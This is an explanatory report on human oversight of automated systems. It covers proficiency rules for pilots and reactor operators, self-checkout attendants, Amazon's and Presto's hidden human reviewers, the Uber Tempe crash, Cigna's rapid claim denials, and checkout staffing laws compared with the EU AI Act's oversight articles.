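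American nuclear power has one of the most explicit rules for keeping operators in practice. *Conditions of licenses*, in the eCFR, requires reactor operators at power plants to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their licences active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours, including a full tour of the plant, under another operator's direction before returning. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written exam every two years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

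An operator could spend all seven shifts watching a plant run normally, so hours on shift don't necessarily give practice at handling a failure. The tests help with this, as does a requirement to practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator if necessary.

The NRC has since introduced a more flexible alternative. It published Part 53, a new licensing framework for reactors, on March 30, 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant must have its own NRC-approved programme for keeping operators proficient, but the rule sets no fixed number of shifts. This could suit a new design whose operators do different work, but it also makes the protection depend more on how well the NRC judges each programme.

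eCFR's *Pilot qualification* sets a simpler rule for airline pilots, who must make at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft every 90 days. They can do these in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must do three under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand. The long-haul captains in the earlier simulator experiment landed more often than the rule requires, and some still flew outside the limits for a licence.

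### The flying that nobody counted

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA didn't know whether airlines had done so, because it had no method for determining how often pilots flew manually. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

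The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments, so in practice the policy allowed almost no manual flying.

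Training didn't clearly make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual skills. One pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA said most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake while being graded. A pilot could therefore pass without showing much of the skill needed if the autopilot failed.

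The FAA replied that a rule it issued in 2013 already added manual exercises, such as flying arrivals and departures by hand and coping with false airspeed readings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General wasn't satisfied, because the FAA hadn't explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. The audit is ten years old, and airlines' practices may have improved since.

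Employers could avoid this gap by testing people as well as recording how much practice they get. Gan and Gan suggest giving reviewers cases with known errors, both with and without the automated checker, and recording false alarms as well as misses. In their example, a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones can distinguish staff who catch half of errors from staff who catch 90%. The test is too imprecise to detect the skill lost in a single period, so employers who want to detect a decline early would need more cases, longer gaps between tests, or results pooled from several reviewers.

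## Pay, authority and blame in monitoring jobs

Someone who does well on such a test may still let errors through at work, because they have too little time to look or no authority to act on what they find. Employers decide how much time and authority workers have, and how much they are paid. But when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on a worker who had little say in how the job was set up.

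### What attendants earn and what they may decide

Moradi and colleagues cite an official estimate that American cashiers earned a median of $13.58 an hour in May 2022, or about $28,000 a year for full-time work. The estimate covers all cashiers, so it doesn't show whether shops pay more for attending self-checkouts. People who alternate between the machines and a staffed till presumably earn the same for both. Only one cashier in the study had changed his career plans because of self-checkout. He took on stockroom shifts hoping for a better-paid job in logistics, so he evidently didn't expect the attendant's role to lead to one.

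Attendants have authority over the machine. They can take an item off the bill, apply a discount, or refuse to approve a bottle of wine. They have much less authority over the customer, since shops tend to tell them not to confront suspected thieves. According to Moradi and colleagues, shops say such rules protect employees and avoid liability.

The rule is sensible, since groceries aren't worth an employee getting hurt. But it gives attendants the least power over the most expensive errors. They can ask a customer about an unscanned tin, but if someone walks out without paying for anything, attendants can often do little more than tell a manager.

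Age checks give attendants their clearest power to refuse a sale, but can also put them at personal risk. In England, selling alcohol to someone under 18 is an offence, and the individual seller can be fined. An attendant who approves a sale without looking because six other customers are waiting may therefore be fined, even though someone else decided how many staff would be on shift.

Attendants are better protected from blame for theft and missed scans because, by the time a stock count reveals the loss, the shop can't easily tell who was on duty.

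Few attendants seem to have any say over the equipment. At an event described by Brookings, a cashier with 41 years of experience said her chain's new self-checkout system "hurt the body" and that nobody had asked how it was working out. Other retail workers in the same research felt they had no influence over how the machines could be improved.

### The people behind Just Walk Out

Customers can see a self-checkout attendant, but they couldn't see the people in India who helped make Amazon's Just Walk Out shops work. Accounts of their work became distorted as they spread.

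The Information first reported on Amazon's Just Walk Out team in India in May 2023, and the story went viral about a year later. In a follow-up, *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024), the reporter, Theo Wayt, explained that the original story had said the team labelled images and videos to train the system and double-checked some transactions. Amazon disputed the exact number of staff but acknowledged that they did both kinds of work.

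The widely repeated figure of 70% comes from the same reporting. Retail Insight Network quotes Wayt as saying that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50. That is 14 to 35 times as many reviews as Amazon wanted. The share of sales reviewed may have been lower than 70%, because one complicated sale could need several reviews.

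Amazon (2024) denied that staff watched live video of shoppers to generate receipts. That denial is compatible with Wayt's account, since people can check a transaction from a recording after the customer has left. The disagreement is about how much checking staff did, and Amazon's post gives no figure.

Someone who corrects a bill may also produce a useful training example, so the same task can be called "labelling" or "reviewing". "Labelling" suggests that the system already works and the worker is improving it, while "reviewing" suggests that the shop depends on the worker to charge customers correctly, which would give them a stronger claim to recognition and pay. Amazon's post doesn't state what its workers earned or how long they had for each case. Retail Insight Network notes that companies often place this kind of work in India because labour there is cheap.

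Amazon has since closed the shops. In 2024 it was replacing Just Walk Out in its larger grocery shops with a trolley that shows a running total. An Amazon executive explained that people buying a lot of items didn't know what they had spent until a receipt arrived by email, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*. In January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close its remaining 15 Go and 57 Fresh shops (Oreskovic, 2026, *Amazon tears down Go in brick-and-mortar reset*).

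Retail Insight Network gives labour-intensive labelling as the reason for the retreat in 2024, but the cost of human review hasn't ended the technology's use. Amazon now supplies it to more than 360 locations run by other companies, up from about 140 in 2024. Many are small shops in places such as stadiums and hospitals, where people buy only a few things. The system may need less help there, or its software may have improved. Amazon's announcement doesn't include a current figure for reviews per 1,000 sales, which would help settle the question.

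### Presto's drive-through orders

The evidence about Presto Automation, an American company that sold a system for taking drive-through orders, is firmer because a regulator investigated it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees American financial markets. SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how the first version of Presto's own technology worked:

1. A customer spoke an order, and software converted the speech to text.
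2. A human agent, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. Software converted the confirmation to speech and played it to the customer.

Agents entered every order in this version, which Presto began to install in September 2022. A more advanced version, tested from June 2023, still needed agents to enter about 70% of orders. Yet Presto told investors in five filings that its product eliminated "human order taking".

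Presto also advertised a "non-intervention" rate of more than 95%, which counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. An order typed in full by someone in Manila would therefore have counted as one without intervention. Presto later disclosed that, even by this measure, the average was 85% for restaurants that used its own technology. Executives knew about the problem, and in January 2023 one complained that the company was advertising its accuracy without disclosing that the AI was doing "NONE of the work".

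The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but didn't fine it, after taking the company's finances into account. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case was about misleading investors, who had a regulator to complain to about the hidden labour. The order includes little more about the agents who did that work than Presto's advertising did. It lists where they worked but not what they earned.

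These agents had little in common with an attendant who steps in when something goes wrong. Faas and colleagues distinguish people who are a necessary part of producing a result from those who can correct or stop what a system would otherwise do without them, and they count only the second kind of work as oversight. By that standard, Presto's first agents weren't overseeing an AI system, because they were doing most of its work.

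Presto later tried to remove the human agents from its drive-thru system. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, its chief executive argued that the agents stepped in too often, which kept the AI from learning to handle unusual orders. Presto warned the restaurants testing the new version that it would probably perform worse at first. According to Restaurant Dive, this version passes an order to restaurant staff when the software detects that it can't finish. Staff who may also be packing bags and taking payments therefore handle the exceptions that agents were hired to deal with.

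### The moral crumple zone

Presto's agents were hidden while the system appeared to work, but operators can become very visible when a system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can take the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The title refers to the front of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, however, the operator is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

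One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Yet managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

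Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots didn't understand what was happening. News reports focused on their confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American aviation rules make the captain directly responsible for the operation of an aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

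Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and that the story reached the public only after months of investigation had found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and famous, and when they could in theory have prevented it.

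Elish doesn't claim that the operators in her main examples did nothing wrong. This makes her idea more credible but harder to test. Nobody has a scale for how much blame fits a given amount of control, and three famous accidents are too few to show how often operators are blamed unfairly. She was writing about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, and set legal liability aside.

At the checkout, the machine often gets the blame instead, because attendants blame it to protect both themselves and their customers. Moradi and colleagues cite an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung in which people held their conversation partner less responsible for a failed exchange if an AI system had suggested replies. One likely reason for the difference is that attendants explain false alarms to customers in person, while the police, the company and the newspapers do most of the explaining after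 a fatal accident.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Elish used the crash as an example while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, was still working on the case. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), allows a better test of her idea.

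Uber's safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch both the road and the software and to take over if necessary. She had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have seen the pedestrian, and would probably have noticed if the driver wasn't watching the road.

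The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking system. Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The table includes Volvo's simulations of what its system would have done.

| Seconds before impact | What happened, or would have happened |
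|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's software detects the woman but never identifies her as a pedestrian |
| 2.5 | Volvo's system would have warned the driver |
| 1.4 | Volvo's system would have started to brake |
| 1.2 | Uber's software determines that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second in case of a false alarm |
| About 1 | The driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, and the software doesn't brake fully because it can no longer prevent the crash |
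| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer away |

In 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, its system avoided the woman. In the other three, it slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour, whereas the actual car hit her at 39.

The evidence against the driver was also strong. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that the phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction around that time. When police recreated the scene, an officer in the car could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

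It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had occasionally met people crossing the road where there was no crossing, but the software still had no way to anticipate this. Managers said they spot-checked video of drivers to see whether they were following the rules, but couldn't document how often. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers, so they could hardly have watched much of the video. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

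Only the driver faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The idea of a moral crumple zone fits this outcome better than its cause. The driver had a clear view, a working brake pedal and a rule against using her phone, so she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments gave misleading readings. It would be odd to call the case against her a mistake. However, she had no control over the decisions to disable the automatic brakes, build in a one-second pause and leave the seat beside her empty. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the company reached a settlement with members of the victim's family, but no one who made those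 decisions was prosecuted.

The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, so Uber could have expected that some of its 254 drivers would eventually look away. An employer therefore shouldn't rely on a rule against phones as its main protection, though this doesn't excuse a driver for watching television. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's warning and braking systems on.

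### Doctors with authority but no time

Unlike the driver in Tempe, who had little to do, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had too much, according to a March 2023 investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to identify claims for tests and procedures that it didn't cover for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor then signed the denials. Under state laws and regulations, a doctor is often expected to judge whether care was medically necessary before an insurer refuses to pay for it. ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said doctors could submit 50 denials at a time without opening the patients' files.

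At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each claim, the same denials would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for those two months. A company might prefer a quick signature to paying for that much of doctors' time.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple way to speed up payment for routine tests, that it approved most claims automatically, and that reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was refused care. These are reasonable points, and a doctor may have little to add if a claim merely has the wrong code. But a patient can still receive an unexpected bill. And if the decision needs no medical judgement, a doctor's signature gives the patient the false impression that someone exercised it.

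These doctors had much higher status than a checkout attendant and could formally overturn any denial, but neither helped the patient because nobody can use that power in a second. Faas and colleagues argue more generally that approving decisions as a matter of routine provides no oversight. The consequences also fell on different people than in Tempe. Patients bore the cost of a wrong denial unless they appealed, while the doctor who signed it would probably never hear of it again.

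### Pay and discretion in AI review jobs

Pay for reviewing AI output varies widely. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that contractors who rated the answers of Google's AI models through the company GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 for more specialised work. One said her time limit for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although she still had to read and check hundreds of words. Mercor, which recruits professionals such as lawyers and doctors to write and grade material for AI developers, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average.

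Both companies sell judgements about AI output, and the higher rate seems to reflect how few people can make the judgements involved. This fits Autor and Thompson's account of expertise. However, Mercor also uses its average to advertise, and the figure may hide wide differences in pay. Most of this work helps to develop or test a model, so a rater who marks an answer as wrong doesn't usually stop anyone from receiving it. Even a well-paid rater may therefore have no authority over the system in use.

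Software developers are the clearest example of people who review AI output and have good pay, respect and real power. Their median pay in the United States was about $133,000 a year in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They can reject an agent's plan, rewrite its code or refuse to release it, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed decided for themselves how closely to read. But reviewing is only one part of the job employers pay them for, so we can't infer from their pay what someone hired only to approve an agent's code would earn.

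The tutors studied by Faas and colleagues found their work mostly autonomous and tolerable, even though their comments changed nothing for most of the term. A reviewer can be free to organise the work and still have no influence on the result, and a survey that measures only autonomy could miss this.

Liability is a particular worry for well-paid reviewers, because they often sign the final decision. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) asked 1,334 American adults to imagine they were jurors. In one version of the case, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. The share was 73% when an AI system had spotted the bleed and 50% when the AI had missed it too.

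The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Participants read short written cases, whereas jurors in a real trial would hear from experts and deliberate together. Still, a doctor who expects juries to think this way has a reason to agree with the AI even when it is probably wrong. Nobody is likely to thank them for overruling a false alarm, but they could end up in court for overruling a correct one. Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so a hospital could make it safer for its doctors to disagree with the AI by recording its false alarms.

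## Laws that require a human supervisor

Hospitals and shops may have little reason to give their reviewers more protection or more time, but lawmakers can require them to. Two recent American laws set staffing rules for self-service checkouts, and the European Union has adopted rules for people who oversee certain AI systems. A law can require a person to be present, limit how many machines they watch, or forbid them from doing other work while watching. It could also require evidence that the person catches errors, but none of these three laws does.

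### Long Beach

Long Beach, a port city in California, became the first American city to set such rules for self-checkout when its ordinance took effect on September 21, 2025. It applies to drug stores and larger food shops. According to California Employment Law Report's *Long Beach Cracks Down on Self Checkout* (2025) and a summary by the law firm Seyfarth, the main requirements are:

- One employee must supervise the machines for every three in use.
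- That employee can't have other duties that would interfere with supervising. Harmless small tasks are presumably allowed.
- At least one staffed till must be open whenever the machines are.
- Customers can buy at most 15 items at a machine. They can't buy alcohol, tobacco or anything else that requires identification, or goods with security tags or from locked cabinets.

The last rule may help attendants as much as the ratio does, because they don't have to check ages and remove security tags as often, which should give them more time to watch for unscanned goods. But retailers in Long Beach say the ban on locked goods has led more staff to intervene at the machines.

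The limit of three machines per employee did not come from a study. The council originally proposed one employee for every two machines. In *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* (Modica, 2025), a memo to the council, the city manager suggested three or four machines per employee as a milder option, or no ratio at all. A limit of three is still stricter than usual, since most of the attendants working alone in ECR's survey oversaw five or more machines.

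The city justified the law as a way to reduce theft, but had no local figures on theft at self-checkouts. Police records don't show which kind of till a thief used. Reported shoplifting of all kinds rose from 1,705 cases in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, then fell by 8% in the first months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024. Because the figures varied this much before the law, a rise or fall afterwards would be weak evidence about its effect.

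Modica explained that in court, the city would most likely have to show only a reasonable factual connection between the rule and public safety. A ratio can meet that standard even if no one has tested whether it works.

The two sides disagreed about whether attendants can prevent theft. Derek Smith of the grocery workers' union, which sponsored the law, said that some workers were overseeing five or six machines, which gave thieves an opportunity and left customers waiting for help. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association replied that most employers discourage staff from intervening in thefts (both in LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out lane rules*). Rose's objection is reasonable for people who walk out without paying, but weaker for missed scans, since an attendant can often get a customer to rescan an item without accusing anyone.

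### Why most of the machines closed

In August 2026, the city published a memo on the law's first 11 months, based on a survey of 13 managers and company representatives. Donegan (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Coffee* that 10 of the 13 establishments had closed their self-checkouts completely and the other three had restricted them.

A shop might do this because the rules can eliminate its savings on wages. In an earlier example, four machines did the work of two staffed tills. At that rate, six machines do the work of three tills, so a shop with one attendant saves two wages. With the two attendants that Long Beach requires, it saves one. Even that saving disappears if the limits on what customers can buy at the machines send so many of them back to the tills that the six machines do the work of only two tills.

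Closing the machines also removes the risk of a lawsuit. Long Beach doesn't enforce the law itself. The original proposal already left enforcement to lawsuits by customers and employees, and Modica's memo supported that choice, estimating that enforcement by the city could take three to five more staff and cost $500,000 to $1 million. The penalty starts at $100 per employee per day and rises by $100 a day to a maximum of $1,000. A shop that was one attendant short for ten days could owe $5,500 plus the other side's legal fees. If that attendant would have worked 12 hours a day at $20 an hour, the shop would have saved only $2,400 in wages.

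Retailers told the city that the rules were complicated and that customers faced longer queues. The 15-item limit is awkward to apply because individually counted produce and bottle deposits can appear as separate lines on the bill. Some chains said they were now more wary of opening shops in Long Beach. Several operators also reported more staff around the checkouts, which the law was meant to achieve. Labour representatives said the law had lightened their members' workload, improved service and made shops safer.

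Both accounts come from interested parties, and the memo summarises the answers without publishing them. The number of shops is small, although it may include most of the affected shops, since LAist counted "more than a dozen" soon after the law took effect. More importantly, the shops may not have decided separately. At least four shops owned by one company, Albertsons, had closed their self-checkouts within about a month, so a few head offices could account for most of the ten closures. Chains that oppose the law also have a reason to let people see its drawbacks while other cities consider copying it.

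Donegan mentions no figures for theft, staff hours or injuries, so we can't tell whether the closures made anyone safer. Cashiers who scan every item should miss fewer than customers do. But those ten shops no longer have self-checkout attendants, so they provide no evidence about whether an attendant watching three machines catches more than one watching six.

California Employment Law Report, a publication for employers, had warned that the city was "effectively regulating automation out of existence". That warning fits the ten closures better than the three shops that kept some machines. A looser ratio or simpler rules about what customers can buy might have kept more machines open, but the city introduced these rules together, so the survey can't separate their effects.

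### Rhode Island

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026) applies across the state from January 1, 2027, but only to grocery stores. It requires one staffed till for every three self-service machines. Grocery Dive describes this more loosely as at least one worker for every three machines, which makes it sound like the rule in Long Beach. The Act does not require a shop to have anyone monitor the machines. Anyone who does monitor them must have no other duties, but the Act does not limit how many machines that person monitors.

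The bill that legislators introduced in January, also called the *Restrictions on Self-Service Checkout Stations Act* (2026), was much stricter. It would have allowed at most two machines per monitor and eight per shop, and required a staffed till for every two machines. Legislators dropped both limits on machines and required fewer staffed tills per machine. The table shows what each version would mean for a shop with six machines.

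| | Minimum number of attendants | Minimum number of staffed tills |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach | 2 | 1 |
| Rhode Island, original bill | 3 | 3 |
| Rhode Island, as enacted | None | 2 |

A Rhode Island shop with three staffed tills could therefore have one attendant watching nine machines. In the queue model, that attendant had about two seconds a minute to watch each one. The rule against other duties would stop the manager from also putting the attendant on a till. That would be an improvement for some workers, but it wouldn't shorten the queue of customers who need help.

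The law makes more sense as protection for cashiers' jobs. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's press release *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026), one of its sponsors called self-checkout "a jobs issue". The other sponsor was more concerned about customers who have to wait for an overworked employee. More staffed tills would help cashiers and customers who prefer a person. They would help attendants only indirectly, if fewer customers used the machines.

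The ratio doesn't apply before 8 a.m. or after 8 p.m., during a declared state of emergency, or during a severe weather alert. These exemptions cover only the ratio, so a person monitoring the machines at 9 p.m. still can't have other duties.

A shop gets only a written warning for its first violation. After that, the daily fine is four hours' pay at the highest rate for the shop's hourly clerks, up to $500. The cap rarely matters, because it lowers the fine only if a clerk earns more than $125 an hour. If clerks earn $20 an hour, a shop that leaves one required till closed for all 12 hours saves $240 in wages and pays an $80 fine. The original bill's fine of eight hours' pay would have been $160, still less than the wages saved. A shop that still hasn't complied 30 days after it receives notice also breaks the state's law on deceptive trade practices, which changes the incentive.

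Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, both in California, have passed laws almost identical to Long Beach's, according to *From Long Beach to Providence* (Rosenquist and Stilley, 2026). Hughes reported for Local News Matters in October 2026 that a San Francisco proposal would require one cashier for every three machines. If "cashier" means someone at a staffed till, the proposal is closer to Rhode Island's rule than to Long Beach's.

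### What the EU requires of AI systems and employers

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Most of the reviewing described so far falls outside these rules. They generally don't cover a programmer who approves an agent's code, but they do cover a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants.

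Article 14 concerns the design of the system and applies mainly to its developer. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the developer must enable the person in charge of oversight to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
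- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer. The organisation must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if the system appears to present a serious enough risk. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

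These requirements address several problems that the checkout laws don't cover. Uber's safety driver had a brake pedal but no control over the software's settings, and the operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments. Article 14 makes the developer partly responsible for poor information and missing controls. Article 26's requirement that supervisors have authority should also rule out a reviewer whose manager expects them to approve everything.

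Neither article limits workload. A recruiter who checks 30 applications in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, while one who checks 400 has 72 seconds. The Act sets no minimum time per application. A regulator could argue that 72 seconds isn't enough for "effective" oversight, or that the "necessary support" includes time. The employer could reply that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. Cigna's doctors also had competence, training and formal authority, but they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial.

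Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a specific number of human checkers only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses by police and border authorities. This prevents one hurried person from deciding alone, but it doesn't limit how many matches the two have to check in a day.

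The Act also doesn't require overseers to keep in practice, whereas American rules set a minimum amount of practice for pilots and reactor operators. An employer has to choose competent people and could reasonably be expected to replace those who lose their competence, but without such a minimum, the employer might not discover the loss until the system failed.

The two articles also don't require evidence that overseers catch errors. Elsewhere, the Act requires developers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, but nobody has to measure how accurate the person checking it is. The duty to help overseers remain aware of automation bias may also have little effect, since the developers in the survey described earlier were no more careful if they had heard of problems with agents.

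Suppose software reduces 400 job applicants to a shortlist of 20, and a recruiter reads them carefully and rejects five. The recruiter is competent and has the power to overrule the software. But a strong applicant whom the software wrongly ranked 150th isn't on the shortlist, so the recruiter never sees the mistake, much like the unscanned bottle in the trolley. Neither article explicitly requires the employer to have someone read a sample of the other 380 applications, though a developer's instructions could.

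This vagueness is reasonable, because the same articles apply to exam marking, border control and medical devices, and no single ratio would make sense for all of them. Even at checkouts, four machines can be harder to supervise than eight. The EU planned to supply more detail through technical standards, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how developers manage quality, and the rest were still in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated that month.

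### When the EU rules apply

Employers don't have to follow Article 26 yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems classed as high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

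White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no change to what Articles 14 and 26 require. The amendments did weaken Article 4's more general duty to train staff who work with AI. Organisations used to have to ensure that these staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, so they face less risk if a particular employee lacks it. Article 26 will still require competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems, but only from the later dates.

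On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed seven of nine bills that unions had promoted, including limits on the use of AI in patient care and in firing people. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. The president of the California Labor Federation said afterwards that there was still work to do to "demand human oversight of these technologies" (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*).

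### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that lawmakers expect too much from human oversight requirements. He reviewed 41 policies on software that governments use to make or support decisions, for example about welfare or criminal justice. Some policies restricted decisions made entirely by software, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others required officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

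Green's first objection is that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. In the research he cites, people struggled to judge how reliable an algorithm's advice was and often overruled it in the wrong cases. Giving officials the right to disagree therefore doesn't ensure they will disagree when the software is wrong.

Green's other objection is that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. Suppose a city wants to use software that predicts which families will neglect their children, and critics show that it is often wrong. The city promises that a caseworker will make every final decision. The promise makes the software easier to adopt but no more accurate. If a prediction later leads to a terrible decision, the city and the software's maker can blame the caseworker. Elish's moral crumple zone describes what happens to the operator after an accident,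 while Green argues that the prospect of human oversight can help a bad system get adopted.

Green proposed what he called institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

More recent evidence partly supports his first objection. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, and conclude that simply combining a person with an AI system often gives worse results than the better of the two alone. Most of these experiments used simpler systems than today's, and their results varied greatly. That variation is a reason to test each arrangement instead of assuming that oversight will fail. A comparison with the better of the two also isn't quite what a city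 needs if it doesn't know in advance whether its caseworkers or its software are better.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept much of this diagnosis but see more value in keeping a person involved. They point out that, besides correcting errors, people can explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect, take responsibility, or slow a process down. An applicant refused a benefit may want to talk to someone even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But this defence depends on the official having time to listen, and it doesn't show that the official makes decisions more accurate. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to decide what the person is for and then regulate the person and the machine as one system.

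Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), also starts from the evidence that overseers are unreliable. He argues that institutions should plan for this, much as democracies limit the power of officials instead of assuming they are good. This answers Green's first objection better than his second, because a second reviewer may catch some of the first one's mistakes but can also make a system that is unfit for use look even more trustworthy.

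Long Beach illustrates a weakness in Green's proposal. Twenty-three people spoke at the council meeting and 13 sent written comments, and the city manager warned about the missing local data, but the council passed the law anyway. Public review can expose a lack of evidence without making lawmakers wait for it. Green's requirement that evidence come first would have to be binding, and someone would have to pay for the research. Private employers also face no public vote when they buy an AI system. Article 26 requires them to inform their workers, who may know where the system fails, but it doesn't give workers a veto.

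### Four things a law can require

The laws differ in ways that the phrase "human oversight" does not convey. The table lists what each law explicitly requires, with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in the last column.

| | Long Beach | Rhode Island | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person to supervise | Yes | No, only cashiers at staffed tills | Yes |
| A limit on how much each person supervises | Three machines | None | None |
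| No competing duties | Yes, if they would interfere | Yes, for anyone monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Measured success at catching errors | No | No | No |

A rule that a supervisor must be present is the easiest of these to check, since an inspector can see whether someone is standing by the machines, but it's also the easiest to satisfy without improving anything. A limit on the number of machines per attendant is nearly as easy to check and gives workers a clear breach to complain about. However, the limit can be wrong for a particular shop, and it becomes outdated when the machines change. If better software halved the number of false alarms, three machines per attendant might be needlessly strict.

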